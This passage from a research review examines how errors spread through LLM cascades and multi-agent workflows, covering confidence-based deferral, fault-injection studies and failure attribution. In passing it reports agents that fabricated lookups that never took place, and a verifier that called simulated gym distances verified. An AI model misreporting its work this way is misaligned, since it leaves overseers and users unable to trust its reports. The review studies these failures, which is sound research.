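JEV makes about 198 errors on the items it keeps, roughly 42% of the cascade's errors, and GPT-6 cannot correct any of them. But an early mistake that can't be corrected only does harm if a later stage would have done better. GPT-6 would get about 210 of the same 3,744 items wrong, so sending them all to it would not reduce the total. When JEV's confidence was 1, the two models were both right or both wrong on all but two of 2,332 items. The true number of JEV's errors is probably also lower than 198, because 171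 of them come from a benchmark with many faulty labels. When a person rechecked a sample of that benchmark, only ten of JEV's 30 apparent errors were real.

Confident errors are more of a problem in other settings. JEV's error rate at high confidence was 7.9% when the worse of two responses was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better one was. A more accurate first model is not necessarily safer. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, 21% of JEV's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made fewer errors overall. In a cascade with a threshold of 0.9, more than half of Gemini's mistakes would never reach the next model.

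Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a second model would catch JEV's confident errors by checking three inexpensive language models' verdicts on 84 of the most confident ones. The models repeated JEV's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold with hindsight, no cascade that began with JEV and deferred to one of these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. Some of the agreement between JEV and the other models may reflect disputed labels, since raters disagreed on most of the confidently misjudged items that several people had rated.

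### How well deferral rules work

A threshold is useful only if confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested three pairs of models on 2,100 decisions about whether a student had shown they understood a mathematical idea. Each small model's output included its confidence as a number, and the cascade passed the less certain decisions to a larger model from the same company. Kappa, in the last two columns, measures agreement with human experts, corrected for chance.

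| Small model | AUROC | Share deferred | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Claude Haiku's confidence was informative enough for its cascade to come close to the large model's performance while deferring only 7% of decisions. The GPT-5.4 nano cascade also came close, but only by deferring nearly half. The Gemini model gave only three confidence values, all near 100%, and no threshold closed the gap to the large model. Deferral only partly helped with the hard cases. On the decisions that the Claude cascade deferred, kappa was 0.21 for the small model and 0.47 for the large one.

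Other confidence signals can fail completely. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured token entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain about its next word. Entropy was close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, so a threshold could not separate them.

Even a perfect signal for when to defer helps little if the second model is rarely right where the first is wrong. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a small model that got 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts right. Its confidence was informative, as the 80% of answers with the highest confidence contained only 25 errors out of 975 (2.6%). But the cascade deferred to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, that correctly answered only 37 of the prompts the small model got wrong and missed 100 that the small model had answered correctly. The best possible deferral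 rule could therefore add about three percentage points of accuracy, and deferring everything would lose about five.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) examines how many stages a language-model cascade should have, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

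Bouchard's explanation is that confidence scores partly measure how hard a question is for every model, so a cascade that uses them passes on many questions that the stronger models also get wrong. To test this, Bouchard simulated scores with the AUROC held at 0.9. When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. Those gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

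### Passing on more than one candidate

A stage can also pass on several possible answers instead of one. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) proposed this for language-processing pipelines. In such a pipeline, one program might work out a sentence's grammar, and the next might use it to identify who did what to whom. Normally the first program passes on only its most probable analysis, even if several others are nearly as probable.

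Finkel, Manning and Ng treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, in which each stage's output is a variable with a probability for every possible value. Their method draws one analysis at random, according to those probabilities, and runs the next stage on it. After many repetitions, it chooses the most common final answer. This improved results on finding who did what to whom and on judging whether one text follows from another.

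The filing pipeline shows why this can help. Suppose a client wants to know whether revenue grew by more than 15% from last year's $400 million. The extractor finds three candidates for this year's revenue: $440 million with probability 0.40, $480 million with probability 0.35, and $484 million, which includes a joint venture, with probability 0.25. If it passes on only the most probable figure, the calculator gets 10% growth and the answer is no. But the other two figures give 20% and 21%, so

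P(yes) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60

and repeated sampling would usually settle on yes. A downstream model can also take the probabilities directly as inputs, so that evidence from a doubtful analysis counts for less.

These methods need more computation, and they depend on the upstream stage giving the right candidate a reasonable probability. If the extractor assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong figure, $440 million, nearly every sample will contain that error. A deferral threshold would miss it too, because the extractor is confident in the wrong answer.

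A shortlist is a simpler version that needs no probabilities. In *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (2026), a keyword search chooses among 70 actions a device can carry out. On one difficult group of requests, its first choice was right 51% of the time, but its first five included the right action 82% of the time. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, chose from those five, accuracy rose to 78%. A longer list also gives the next stage more wrong options. Going from three candidates to five raised the highest accuracy the next stage could reach from 74% to 82%. But one of the weaker rerankers, which choose from the list, fell from 60.8% accuracy to 60.2%.

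In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the first model produces a set of possible answers. The system accepts the answer if the set contains only one and defers the question if it contains several. Labelled examples determine how large the sets must be to include the right answer in, for example, 95% of cases. The system can accept a wrong answer only when the set leaves out the right one, so it should do this on at most 5% of similar questions at that stage. The designer can therefore limit in advance how many confident errors get through. In a longer cascade, the error limits for each stage can add up, so each has to be stricter to keep the same overall guarantee.

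## How much does the final answer change when an error is placed at each stage?

The design of a cascade classifier determines which errors later stages can undo. In a language-model workflow, an agent may correct, copy or ignore almost any error it receives, so researchers have to inject faults and measure the effect. Early errors do the most damage in some experiments, and late errors do in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers injected and what the later agents could see.

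### Why the last stage looks most sensitive

Ro and colleagues made the broadest comparison of error positions. They had a language model plan workflows for benchmarks in instruction following, mathematics and coding, which produced more than 100 different graphs and over 15,000 recorded runs. They injected faults by replacing a stage's instructions (29% of faults), removing some or all of the history it received from upstream (19%), or replacing its output with a faulty one (53%). These proportions come from the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted in real systems.

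Faults in last stages lowered final accuracy the most. First stages came next, and middle stages were the least sensitive.

The result for last stages follows almost automatically from the method, because replacing the last stage's output replaces the final answer. Suppose a workflow gets 60% of its answers right. If 53% of the faults replace the final answer with a wrong one, those faults alone lower accuracy by 0.53 × 60 ≈ 32 points, however good the agents are. A faulty output from any earlier stage goes through at least one more agent, which may correct it before it affects the answer. The last-stage result is therefore weak evidence of how agents treat the errors they receive.

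The gap between the first and middle stages is more informative, because in a simple chain with the same carry-over factor below 1 at every handoff, the first stage would be the least sensitive. Ro and colleagues suggest that later stages can often correct a mistake made in the middle, whereas an early misreading of the instructions spreads through the whole workflow. The shape of the graphs may also contribute, since a first stage may feed several parallel branches while a middle stage may lie on just one.

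Sensitivity also rose strongly with the number of inputs a stage combines, but last stages often merge several branches, so this may partly be the same finding. The number of stages that a stage feeds made almost no difference. This can be reconciled with the earlier example in which one wrong revenue figure spoiled five ratios. A first stage with only one direct recipient can still determine everything that follows. Also, when a workflow merges several branches into one answer, that answer can still be right when some branches contain errors, whereas every wrong ratio counted in the example.

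Ro and colleagues pooled the three kinds of fault, so their ranking can't show whether first stages are sensitive to errors in general or mainly to altered instructions. A first stage has no upstream history, so the fault that removes history should do little there. If they included that fault at first stages, the ranking may understate how much the other two matter there.

### Errors in instructions

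In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its profile so that it would introduce subtle mistakes or by intercepting its messages and altering a fifth of the lines. In most experiments, the faulty agent did the main work, such as writing the code, and a different agent produced the final result.

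A smaller test on coding compared the effects of faults in agents that direct the work and in agents that carry it out. MetaGPT imitates a software company, in which a product manager writes requirements for the engineers. It scored 22.0 out of 100 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. In Camel, a "user" agent gives instructions to an "assistant" agent. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty user and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. Huang and colleagues think these results support the idea that agents in charge of the broader task matter more.

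The evidence is limited, since the difference is about eight of the benchmark's 164 problems for MetaGPT and six or seven for Camel. Camel is also a poor test of how an error's position matters, because its user agent both gives the instructions and produces the final result.

In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a one-second delay to the first planning call of ChatDev, another simulated software company. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average (median 14), which they describe as the delay cascading through the workflow. But a delay doesn't change the content of any message, and the system is partly random, so a good part of the slowdown may be variation between runs.

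Instruction errors may last longer than factual ones because an agent that would question an implausible number could still carry out a bad instruction. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent architectures. Some of these faults changed the user's request before any agent saw it. One version asked for a 10% discount on orders over $100 but capped the discount at $5, and another replaced "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". Stronger models were not consistently more robust, and they were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed them more strictly.

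### Errors in the shared input

A corrupted request also differs from an agent's own mistake in that every agent may receive it. Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters in the six workflows they used to test REPA, which include a sequence, a vote, a debate and a feedback loop. They changed one concrete detail in the input text, such as a date or a name, and gave the altered version either to every agent that reads the shared input or to only one agent.

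When all the agents received the altered text, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent did, it fell by about 2 to 4 points.

The filing pipeline shows why the gap is so large. A writer that has the filing can correct the extractor's mistake. But if the copy of the filing contains the wrong number, checking against it just as carefully will only confirm the error. Agreement between agents also becomes misleading, because they all rely on the same bad source.

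The larger figure therefore measures the harm done by a bad source, not the influence of the first stage. In a strict pipeline, however, the two are much the same, because the calculator works only from the extractor's output. An extraction error has the same effect as an error in the filing.

The smaller figure doesn't mean that downstream agents corrected most of the errors. In a vote, for instance, the other agents can outvote the misled one without noticing its mistake. Yu and colleagues also altered what an agent read, not what it wrote, so the agent had a chance to reject the false detail itself. In a separate experiment, they replaced agents' output with a placeholder, and accuracy across the six workflows fell from about 0.32 to 0.17. Some of those runs disabled two agents, and others disabled the last one, which automatically spoils the final answer. Still, the result suggests that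 a single agent's complete failure can lower accuracy by far more than 2 to 4 points.

The effect of an error in the shared input depended heavily on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh of agents, which kept 21% of its original accuracy, and from 0.34 to 0.28 in the feedback loop, which kept 82%. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow before the injection, but it lost 21 to 33 points when all agents saw the error, perhaps partly because it had more right answers to lose.

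### Do errors fade when every agent sees the prompt?

Jamshidi and colleagues gave each agent the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains they report, they tracked errors that the models made on their own rather than planting any. The chains covered ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The drop in unsupported content mentioned earlier, from 0.422 to 0.272, and the small loss of factual accuracy came from the three-agent chains. In the two-agent chains, the score for unsupported content fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

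They also matched individual claims from one answer to the next. Of the changes they classified, 35% were corrections and 19% weakened a false claim. Another 21% left the false claim as it was, and 7% made it worse. In 11% of cases the claim disappeared, which lowers the score for unsupported content but can also remove useful detail. Corrections were more common at the second handoff (39%) than at the first (32%).

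This is weaker evidence that early errors fade than it looks, because the models also changed along the chain. GPT-5.3's average score across all its answers, 0.418, equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's average, 0.272, equals the score of third agents. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA always went third. Some of the improvement could therefore come from LLaMA making fewer unsupported claims, whatever the earlier agents wrote.

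A second experiment, which tried all six orders of the three models, helps to separate the two explanations. Each row of the table gives the results for both orders of the first two models:

| Last model | Final score for unsupported content | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

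GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and about 0.332 when it went last, so its answers improved by 0.086 when it had two earlier answers to work from. That is a little over half of the 0.150 improvement in the main experiment, and the rest may be due to the change of model. The small loss of factual accuracy nearly vanishes when the model stays the same, with GPT-5.3 scoring about 0.79 in both positions.

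The table also shows that the order of the first two models mattered little. Swapping them changed the final score by 0.008 to 0.018, whereas the average score was 0.065 higher with GPT-5.3 last than with LLaMA last. A low carry-over factor would produce this pattern. However, the agents were all answering the same question, so the last one could write a good answer without relying on the others. In the filing pipeline, each stage does a different job, so the writer can't do this unless it has the filing.

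The evidence also covers chains of at most three agents. Jamshidi and colleagues list injected errors and chains of five and seven agents in their experimental design, but report no separate results for either.

### Lost messages and second copies

The same fault can do more harm early or late in a pipeline, depending on the task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Messages Go Wrong* by disrupting messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three models. In their sequential workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, which uses tools and passes its evidence to a verifier. The verifier reports to a final agent, which makes the decision. Their "flat" workflow also links the worker directly to the final agent.

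One experiment deleted a message at one of three points: the request for action, the observation returned by a tool, or the worker's handoff of evidence. The table gives success rates on tasks that involve a website's administration pages, counting only cases where the workflow succeeded when no message was missing.

| Model | Workflow | No request | No observation | No evidence handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
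| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sequential | 91% | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Flat | 87% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sequential | 72% | 76% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Flat | 75% | 79% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sequential | 56% | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Flat | 55% | 35% | 100% |

In the sequential workflow, every run failed when data was lost at the evidence handoff, but runs often succeeded after earlier losses. The worker uses its tools in a loop, so it may get another observation after one goes missing. Zhou and colleagues checked 110 DeepSeek runs with a missing observation, in the sequential workflow and a third workflow with a supervisor. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. By the evidence handoff, the worker had finished using its tools, so it could not replace what was lost.

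The order reversed in the flat workflow on three other groups of tasks, which involved Reddit-style forums, software repairs and office work. Losing a request or an observation always made the task fail, because no later step obtained the information again. Losing the evidence handoff was often harmless, with success rates of 93% to 100% on the forum tasks and 79% to 100% on the software repairs. Success rates on office work varied more, from 43% to 100%.

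The benefit of the direct link is partly built into this experiment, like the high sensitivity of last stages in Ro and colleagues' work. Zhou and colleagues copied the evidence before applying the fault, and the link carries that copy. When messages were lost, the link raised success by about 67 percentage points at the evidence handoff but by less than one point at the two earlier handoffs, where both routes depended on the same missing information. Across all the faults in their main experiment, the flat workflow succeeded 53.0% of the time and the sequential one 3.3%, but five of the six kinds of fault hit the evidence handoff.

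How well a hierarchical team withstands errors seems to depend on whether its final agent has a second source for the information, which would explain an apparent conflict between two papers. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical teams were the most robust, with an average drop in performance of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for flat teams and 23.7% for linear ones. (Their conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, of 9.2% and 12.1% for the two ways of introducing errors.) In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the hierarchical workflow succeeded only 3.2% of the time, no better than the sequential one. The term "hierarchical" is a poor guide to whether the final agent has a second source, because the two papers use it for different structures. In one of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, a judge reads competing answers from two debaters, whereas Zhou and colleagues'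 supervisor gets its evidence from one worker by one route.

A loop can help in a similar way, because it lets an early agent act again after others have responded. Jia and colleagues found that architectures with loops neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

Message loss is also easier to notice than wrong content. A failure is silent if the workflow continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, none of those caused by a missing evidence handoff were silent, compared with 76% of those with partly missing content and 26% of those with wrong content. Some of these runs gave the correct answer but counted as failures because the scoring for certain tasks also required the final agent to have received the supporting evidence.

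Huang and colleagues likewise found that more obvious errors can do less damage. When they raised the share of altered lines in a message from 40% to 60%, performance improved in three of their six systems, apparently because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one case, an agent spotted an error injected into code and asked for a new version, which also fixed a mistake already in the original. Experiments with obvious errors may therefore make early errors look easier to repair than they usually are.

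### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | Fault | What later agents had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ro and colleagues | Altered instructions, missing history or replaced output | Their own instructions and upstream material | Last stages most sensitive, then first, then middle |
| Huang and colleagues, coding test | One agent with a faulty profile | Messages from the other agents | Faulty directing agents slightly worse |
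| Yu and colleagues | False detail in the input | A clean copy, or the same false detail | Small loss with a clean copy, large loss without |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Models' own errors | Original prompt and all earlier answers | Unsupported content fell, and the last model mattered most |
| Zhou and colleagues, sequential workflow, administration tasks | Missing message | Repeated tool use until the evidence handoff | Late loss worst |
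| Zhou and colleagues, flat workflow, forum and software tasks | Missing message | A second copy, but only of the final evidence | Early loss worst |

Early errors did the most damage when they removed something that no later stage could recover. Weaker evidence suggests that they also do the most damage when they change what the agents are trying to do. Early errors had less effect when later agents had the original prompt or another chance to look something up. These conditions fit the carry-over factor well, since each changes the repair rate. A stage's position alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much an error there will change the final answer.

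The experiments can't show how much each condition contributes, because several things changed at once. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the prompt but also had every agent do the same job. Huang and colleagues' faulty product manager came earlier than the coder and also had a different role. Zhou and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of stage, since they moved one fault through the same workflow, but the fault removed a request at one stage and a piece of evidence at another.

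A better experiment would put comparable errors into every stage of one workflow, first with the original task available to later stages and then without it. Bu and colleagues vary that access directly in their work on strict pipelines. Reporting retention for each stage would also avoid the problem with last stages. If the fault always replaces a stage's output with a wrong one, retention at the last stage must be zero. Retention above zero at an earlier stage then means that later stages corrected the error or didn't depend on the output.

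## Where do naturally occurring failures begin?

Injecting faults shows how much an error affects the outcome, but the experimenter chooses where to put the error. To find out where errors arise in ordinary use, researchers read the logs of failed runs and look for the step that caused each failure, a process called *failure attribution*. Some of these studies trace most failures to early steps, partly because of how they define the cause.

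### Choosing one step to blame

Most work on attribution uses a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run, replace the wrong action at step t with a right one, and ask whether the run would now succeed. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the corrected run, the error at step t is *decisive* when

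Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several errors are decisive, the earliest one gets the label. For the Who&When dataset, annotators read each log and judged what would have happened if an error had been corrected. Nobody tested these judgments by rerunning the system.

This definition is biased towards blaming early steps in two ways. The obvious one is the tie-break. Suppose the extractor picks the wrong revenue figure, and a calculator that checked its inputs would have caught the error. Correcting either stage would fix the report, but the tie-break attributes the failure only to the extractor.

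In the corrected run, Zhang and colleagues leave every step before step t unchanged and make every step after it correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, because the steps before it were already right and the correction makes the later ones right too. This holds even if the agents recovered from the first mistake and failed for some other reason.

The first error in a run can tend to come early even when every step is equally likely to fail. Suppose a run has 30 steps, each with an independent 10% chance of error. Among runs with at least one error, the median position of the first error is step 7, less than a quarter of the way through.

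The annotators of Who&When applied the rule less mechanically, looking for the most serious mistakes, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The dataset has 126 failed runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 58 by Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs four other agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the labelled step comes on average 37% of the way through the generated teams' runs and 46% of the way through Magentic-One's. Labels spread evenly over the runs would average 50%, so these fall only slightly early.

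A different definition of the decisive step can place it at the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif studied τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline or retail customers and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. They defined the decisive step as the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. In the filing example, that step might be sending the finished report to the client, long after the extractor's mistake.

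Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11%) contained a point of no return, a step after which success was no longer possible. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label goes to the step where it gave up. Always choosing the last step therefore matches the label 96% of the time on one set of retail runs, without any information from the log. The share of failures with a point of no return ranged from none for one agent on airline tasks to 87% for another on telecom tasks. Many failures have no single step that counts as the origin under every reasonable definition.

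### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looked for where the failure began in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. Claude, a language model, read each log in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. This excludes mistakes that the agents repaired, which Zhang and colleagues' definition would include if read literally.

In the Who&When runs, failures began at a median of 18% of the way through and became visible after a further 67% of the run. The paper cites a similar pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in 1,794 coding-agent runs.

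Recording the first fault in each run favors early origins, but that probably doesn't explain all of this result. The generated teams' runs had a median length of nine steps. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, each would need about a 30% chance of error for the typical first fault to come that early in a nine-step run. More than 80% of failed runs would then contain a second fault, but the study recorded a second, independent fault in only 34 of the 95 runs (36%). This calculation is rough, and an annotator who has found one fault may not look hard for another, but it suggests that early steps did go wrong more often than later ones.

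Many of these early faults were errors in the instructions or the plan. In ten runs, the manager of a generated team gave the other agents a garbled task or a different one, so the agents that answered never received the real question. Across the whole sample, the most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a lookup that never took place.

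The human labels provide a partial check on the origins the model identified. The model's choice matched the step humans labelled as decisive in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Where it came earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan or a list of facts, and the labelled step acted on it. Where it came later, the labelled step was mostly a real error that the agents then fixed. The paper does not report how well human annotators agreed on its own records, so this comparison is the main evidence that those records are accurate.

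Later agents often had enough information to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded to a problem in 34 runs, but never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action without correcting the false assumption behind it.

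The study also found a problem with the Who&When labels. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator.

### Questions that every stage gets wrong

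In the pipeline that Barrak studied, a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it after seeing the planner's choice, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. Barrak records where a failure began by comparing each answer with the correct one:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
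| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

The last row includes questions that each stage would have got wrong alone. Suppose, for example, that no stage uses another's output. Of 1,000 questions, all three stages get 100 wrong because they are too hard, and each stage independently gets 5% of the rest wrong. The critic's answer is then wrong 145 times. Barrak's rule assigns about 43 of these failures to the critic, two to the executor and 100 (69%) to the planner, even though the planner had no influence on the critic's answers.

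Barrak concludes that most failures the pipeline could not recover from began with the planner, and supports this with the share of questions that each model got wrong in that role:

| Planner | PythonIO (programming) | AGIEval (exam questions) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.9% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 28.6% |

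These figures measure frequency, not the planner's share of failures, and they depend heavily on the task. Gemini was wrong 19 times as often on LogiQA as on PythonIO.

The final accuracies in the same paper show that later stages corrected many planner errors. GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers as planner on AGIEval, in two pipelines that together produced only 84 wrong final answers, so later stages must have corrected at least 129 of the 213, or 61%. With Gemini as planner on the same questions, there were 58 wrong planner answers and 57 wrong final answers. Later stages may have copied nearly all of Gemini's mistakes, or the questions Gemini got wrong may have been too hard for the other models as well. Running the executor and critic without the planner's answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

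### Inherited errors in long tasks

Some studies label every wrong step in a run instead of picking one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 68 data-analysis tasks averaging 33 requests each. Later requests build on earlier results, for instance by reusing a group of customers that the agent defined ten requests earlier. A *cascade error* is a wrong answer that the agent reached by handling the current request correctly but starting from a wrong earlier result.

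Cascade errors were the largest category. Combined with two related categories, forgetting earlier information and using the wrong version of a result, their share of wrong answers ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. The coding agent Codex labelled all 3,207 wrong answers, and people who relabelled 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with it 82% of the time.

These percentages are based on wrong answers, not original mistakes. If an agent defines the customer group wrongly at request 3 and uses that definition correctly in 20 later requests, it makes one original error and 20 cascade errors. The result is good evidence that early errors can do a lot of damage when many later steps depend on them, but it doesn't show that errors are more likely to start early. Accuracy also fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of the tasks. Some of that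 fall may be because requests that depend on more earlier results are also harder.

Xu and colleagues tried to test the effect of accumulated errors directly by clearing GPT-5.4's stored variables and results partway through each task. This slightly helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well, which fits with a reset clearing both errors and useful work. However, they sorted the tasks by accuracy on the same answers they then used to measure the change. Chance variation between runs would push the results in the same direction, because unusually low or high scores tend to move closer to the average the second time.

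In shorter workflows, *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) classed 63% of faulty steps as inherited. The test cases came from customer service, data analysis and document processing, with averages of four to six steps per run. A faulty step counted as inherited if a step feeding it also scored below a threshold. Like Barrak's rule, this one can't distinguish an inherited error from separate failures by two stages on the same hard case.

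### How reliable automatic attribution is

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The three annotators of Who&When spent 84 hours between them on 184 runs. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the error in a log: reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The table compares the best of these results with later ones and with a rule that always guesses the same position. Each figure is the share of runs in which the method identified the exact step.

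| Method | Magentic-One | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position | 12% (always last) | 16% (always first) |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 8.8% | 25.5% |
| Best result listed by Naagarajan and Streif, 2026 | 28% | 52% |

On the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o did worse than the simple rule of always naming the last step. In the same 2025 paper, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 13.8%, barely better than that rule.

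The newest methods do considerably better. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use the results of which others, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. With both groups of runs pooled, it found the exact step in up to 52.7% of cases and the responsible agent in up to 72.3%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 50.0% for the step and 72.3% for the agent. Agent accuracy matters more for identifying which stage fails, because one agent may act many times.

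The improvement comes mostly from better methods of analysis. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log, the models found the step in only 15% to 18% of cases. The same approach found it in 68% to 72% of cases on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of runs with deliberately injected errors. Natural errors may be subtler than injected ones, and their labels are more open to dispute.

Attribution methods can also be biased. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a definition like that of Who&When and had annotators trace each false claim back to its source. The five commercial models tested located an average of 54.9% of reasoning errors but only 26.9% of planning errors. An automatic count could therefore miss many early planning errors or attribute them to a later step. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, at 11.6%, so being early isn't the only thing that makes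 an error hard to locate. The benchmark excludes runs on which four models agreed, which makes it harder than an ordinary sample. It also can't show how common planning errors are, because Liu and colleagues balanced the categories.

Other methods may favour early steps instead. *StepFinder* (2026) uses each step's position to focus on early steps. This may improve its score on labels that favour those steps, but it makes the method poorly suited to testing whether failures start early.

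### What the logs of failed runs leave out

Most of these datasets contain only failures, so even perfect labels would not show how much early stages matter. In the filing pipeline, the extractor made 60 errors in 1,000 runs, and later stages corrected 24 of them. Someone who read only the logs of the pipeline's 60 wrong reports would get the extractor's share of failures right. But later stages would appear never to correct extraction errors, when they actually corrected 40%. The reader also couldn't calculate the extractor's error rate without the logs of the successful runs.

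The same weakness affects the finding that agents acted on contradicting evidence in only seven of 68 failed runs. If acting on such evidence usually rescues a run, most of the runs in which agents did so succeeded, so the sample of failed runs excludes them.

The share of failures that begin at a given stage is reliable only when each failure has one cause. If a run contains two faults, the share depends on which one is counted as the cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest one.

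A better test is to replace the output of the step labeled as the cause with a correct one, then score the later steps again. Guo and colleagues did this for 30 failed runs, and the results supported the label in 26. This is much stronger evidence than a label alone that an upstream error was doing harm, although the same judge model scored both the original steps and the corrected runs. Even in those 26 runs, a later stage might have prevented the failure by checking its input.

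## Which stage should get the strongest model?

Researchers can inject errors into one stage and measure how much worse the whole pipeline performs, or give that stage a stronger model and measure how much the pipeline improves. If the stronger model changes only how often that stage makes errors of its own, the improvement depends on the stage's share of final failures. In the filing pipeline, for example, halving the errors that start at the extractor would prevent 18 wrong reports per 1,000 filings, compared with 7.5 for the writer and 4.5 for the calculator.

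A later stage can also help by repairing errors it receives. Of the extractor's 60 errors, 45 reach the writer, which catches nine. If a stronger writer with access to the filing caught 30, it would prevent 21 more wrong reports, and the last stage would be the best place for the strong model.

### Condensing the sources and answering from the summary

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-stage pipeline in which the last stage can do little to repair earlier errors. A *compressor* reads a long document and summarizes the parts relevant to a given question. A *predictor* then answers the question using only the summary. If the summary leaves out a fact, the predictor can only guess it, much as a reranker cannot rank a document that the retriever missed.

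The table shows the effect of using larger models on two sets of questions. LongHealth is about patients' hospital records, and FinanceBench is about companies' financial reports. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Change | LongHealth | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor from 1–1.5 to 7–8 billion | Up to 3.1 times as accurate | Up to 2.6 times as accurate |
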